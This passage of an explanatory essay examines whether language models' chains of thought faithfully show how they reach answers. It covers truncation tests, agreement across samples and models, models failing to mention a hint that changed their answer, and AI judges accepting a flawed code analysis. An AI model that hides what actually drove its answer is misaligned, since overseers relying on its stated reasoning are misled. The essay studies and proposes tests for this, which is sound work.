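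Many early answers seem to have been placeholders, given only because the model had to answer. Mo and colleagues asked two models for an answer at the same points in their reasoning, using two different wordings of the request. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the last third. Two people also read 134 cases in which the model gave the same wrong answer more than once, and judged that it had settled on that answer in only about a quarter of them.

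When a test cuts a rationale short, the model's answer depends partly on how the researcher asks for it, so a different wording could make the same rationale look more or less important. This problem may be smaller in Lanham and colleagues' experiment, where the rationales averaged only four sentences.

Ten matching answers from separate samples are better evidence that the answer is right than ten matching answers taken from one chain of reasoning as it grows. Each new answer from the chain follows the same earlier text, including any mistake in it. Separate samples each start again from the question, so a mistake in one need not appear in the others. Their agreement still doesn't establish why each sample gave that answer.

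### Matching reasons from different models

Suppose three models all answer 9 to the apples problem and all write 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. They may all have used those steps, but they would probably write the same lines even if one of them had taken the answer from memory. The problem has one obvious solution, and all three models have probably learned from many worked examples like it.

No known study tests whether matching rationales are more faithful than differing ones. Young's results suggest that rationales could match and still give a reader no sign of what changed the answers. When a hint about an earlier conversation changed a model's answer, the model failed to acknowledge the hint in its chain of thought 64.5% of the time. If such a hint changed three models' answers and each independently omitted it at that rate, all three would omit it 27% of the time. The figure would be higher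 if models tend to leave out the same kinds of influence.

Agreement among models that read a rationale isn't much better evidence. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models check the DeepSeek model's analyses of computer code. In one, the DeepSeek model claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory. All three judges accepted this claim, although their input included the correct answer. Two human experts rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same null character. Of 34 incorrect analyses by three models, the panel marked only 4 as incorrect.

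These judges came from one developer, so they may have missed the same errors. The analysis could also have accurately recorded mistaken reasoning. The judges' agreement couldn't show whether it did, because they were given only the text and not the process that produced it.

A researcher would have to test each model separately to learn how it reached its answer. One way would be to insert the same error into a rationale that three models share and let each model continue from there. If all three changed their answers to fit the error, the shared step probably affected each of them. If only one did, the models would have reached the answer differently despite giving the same rationale.
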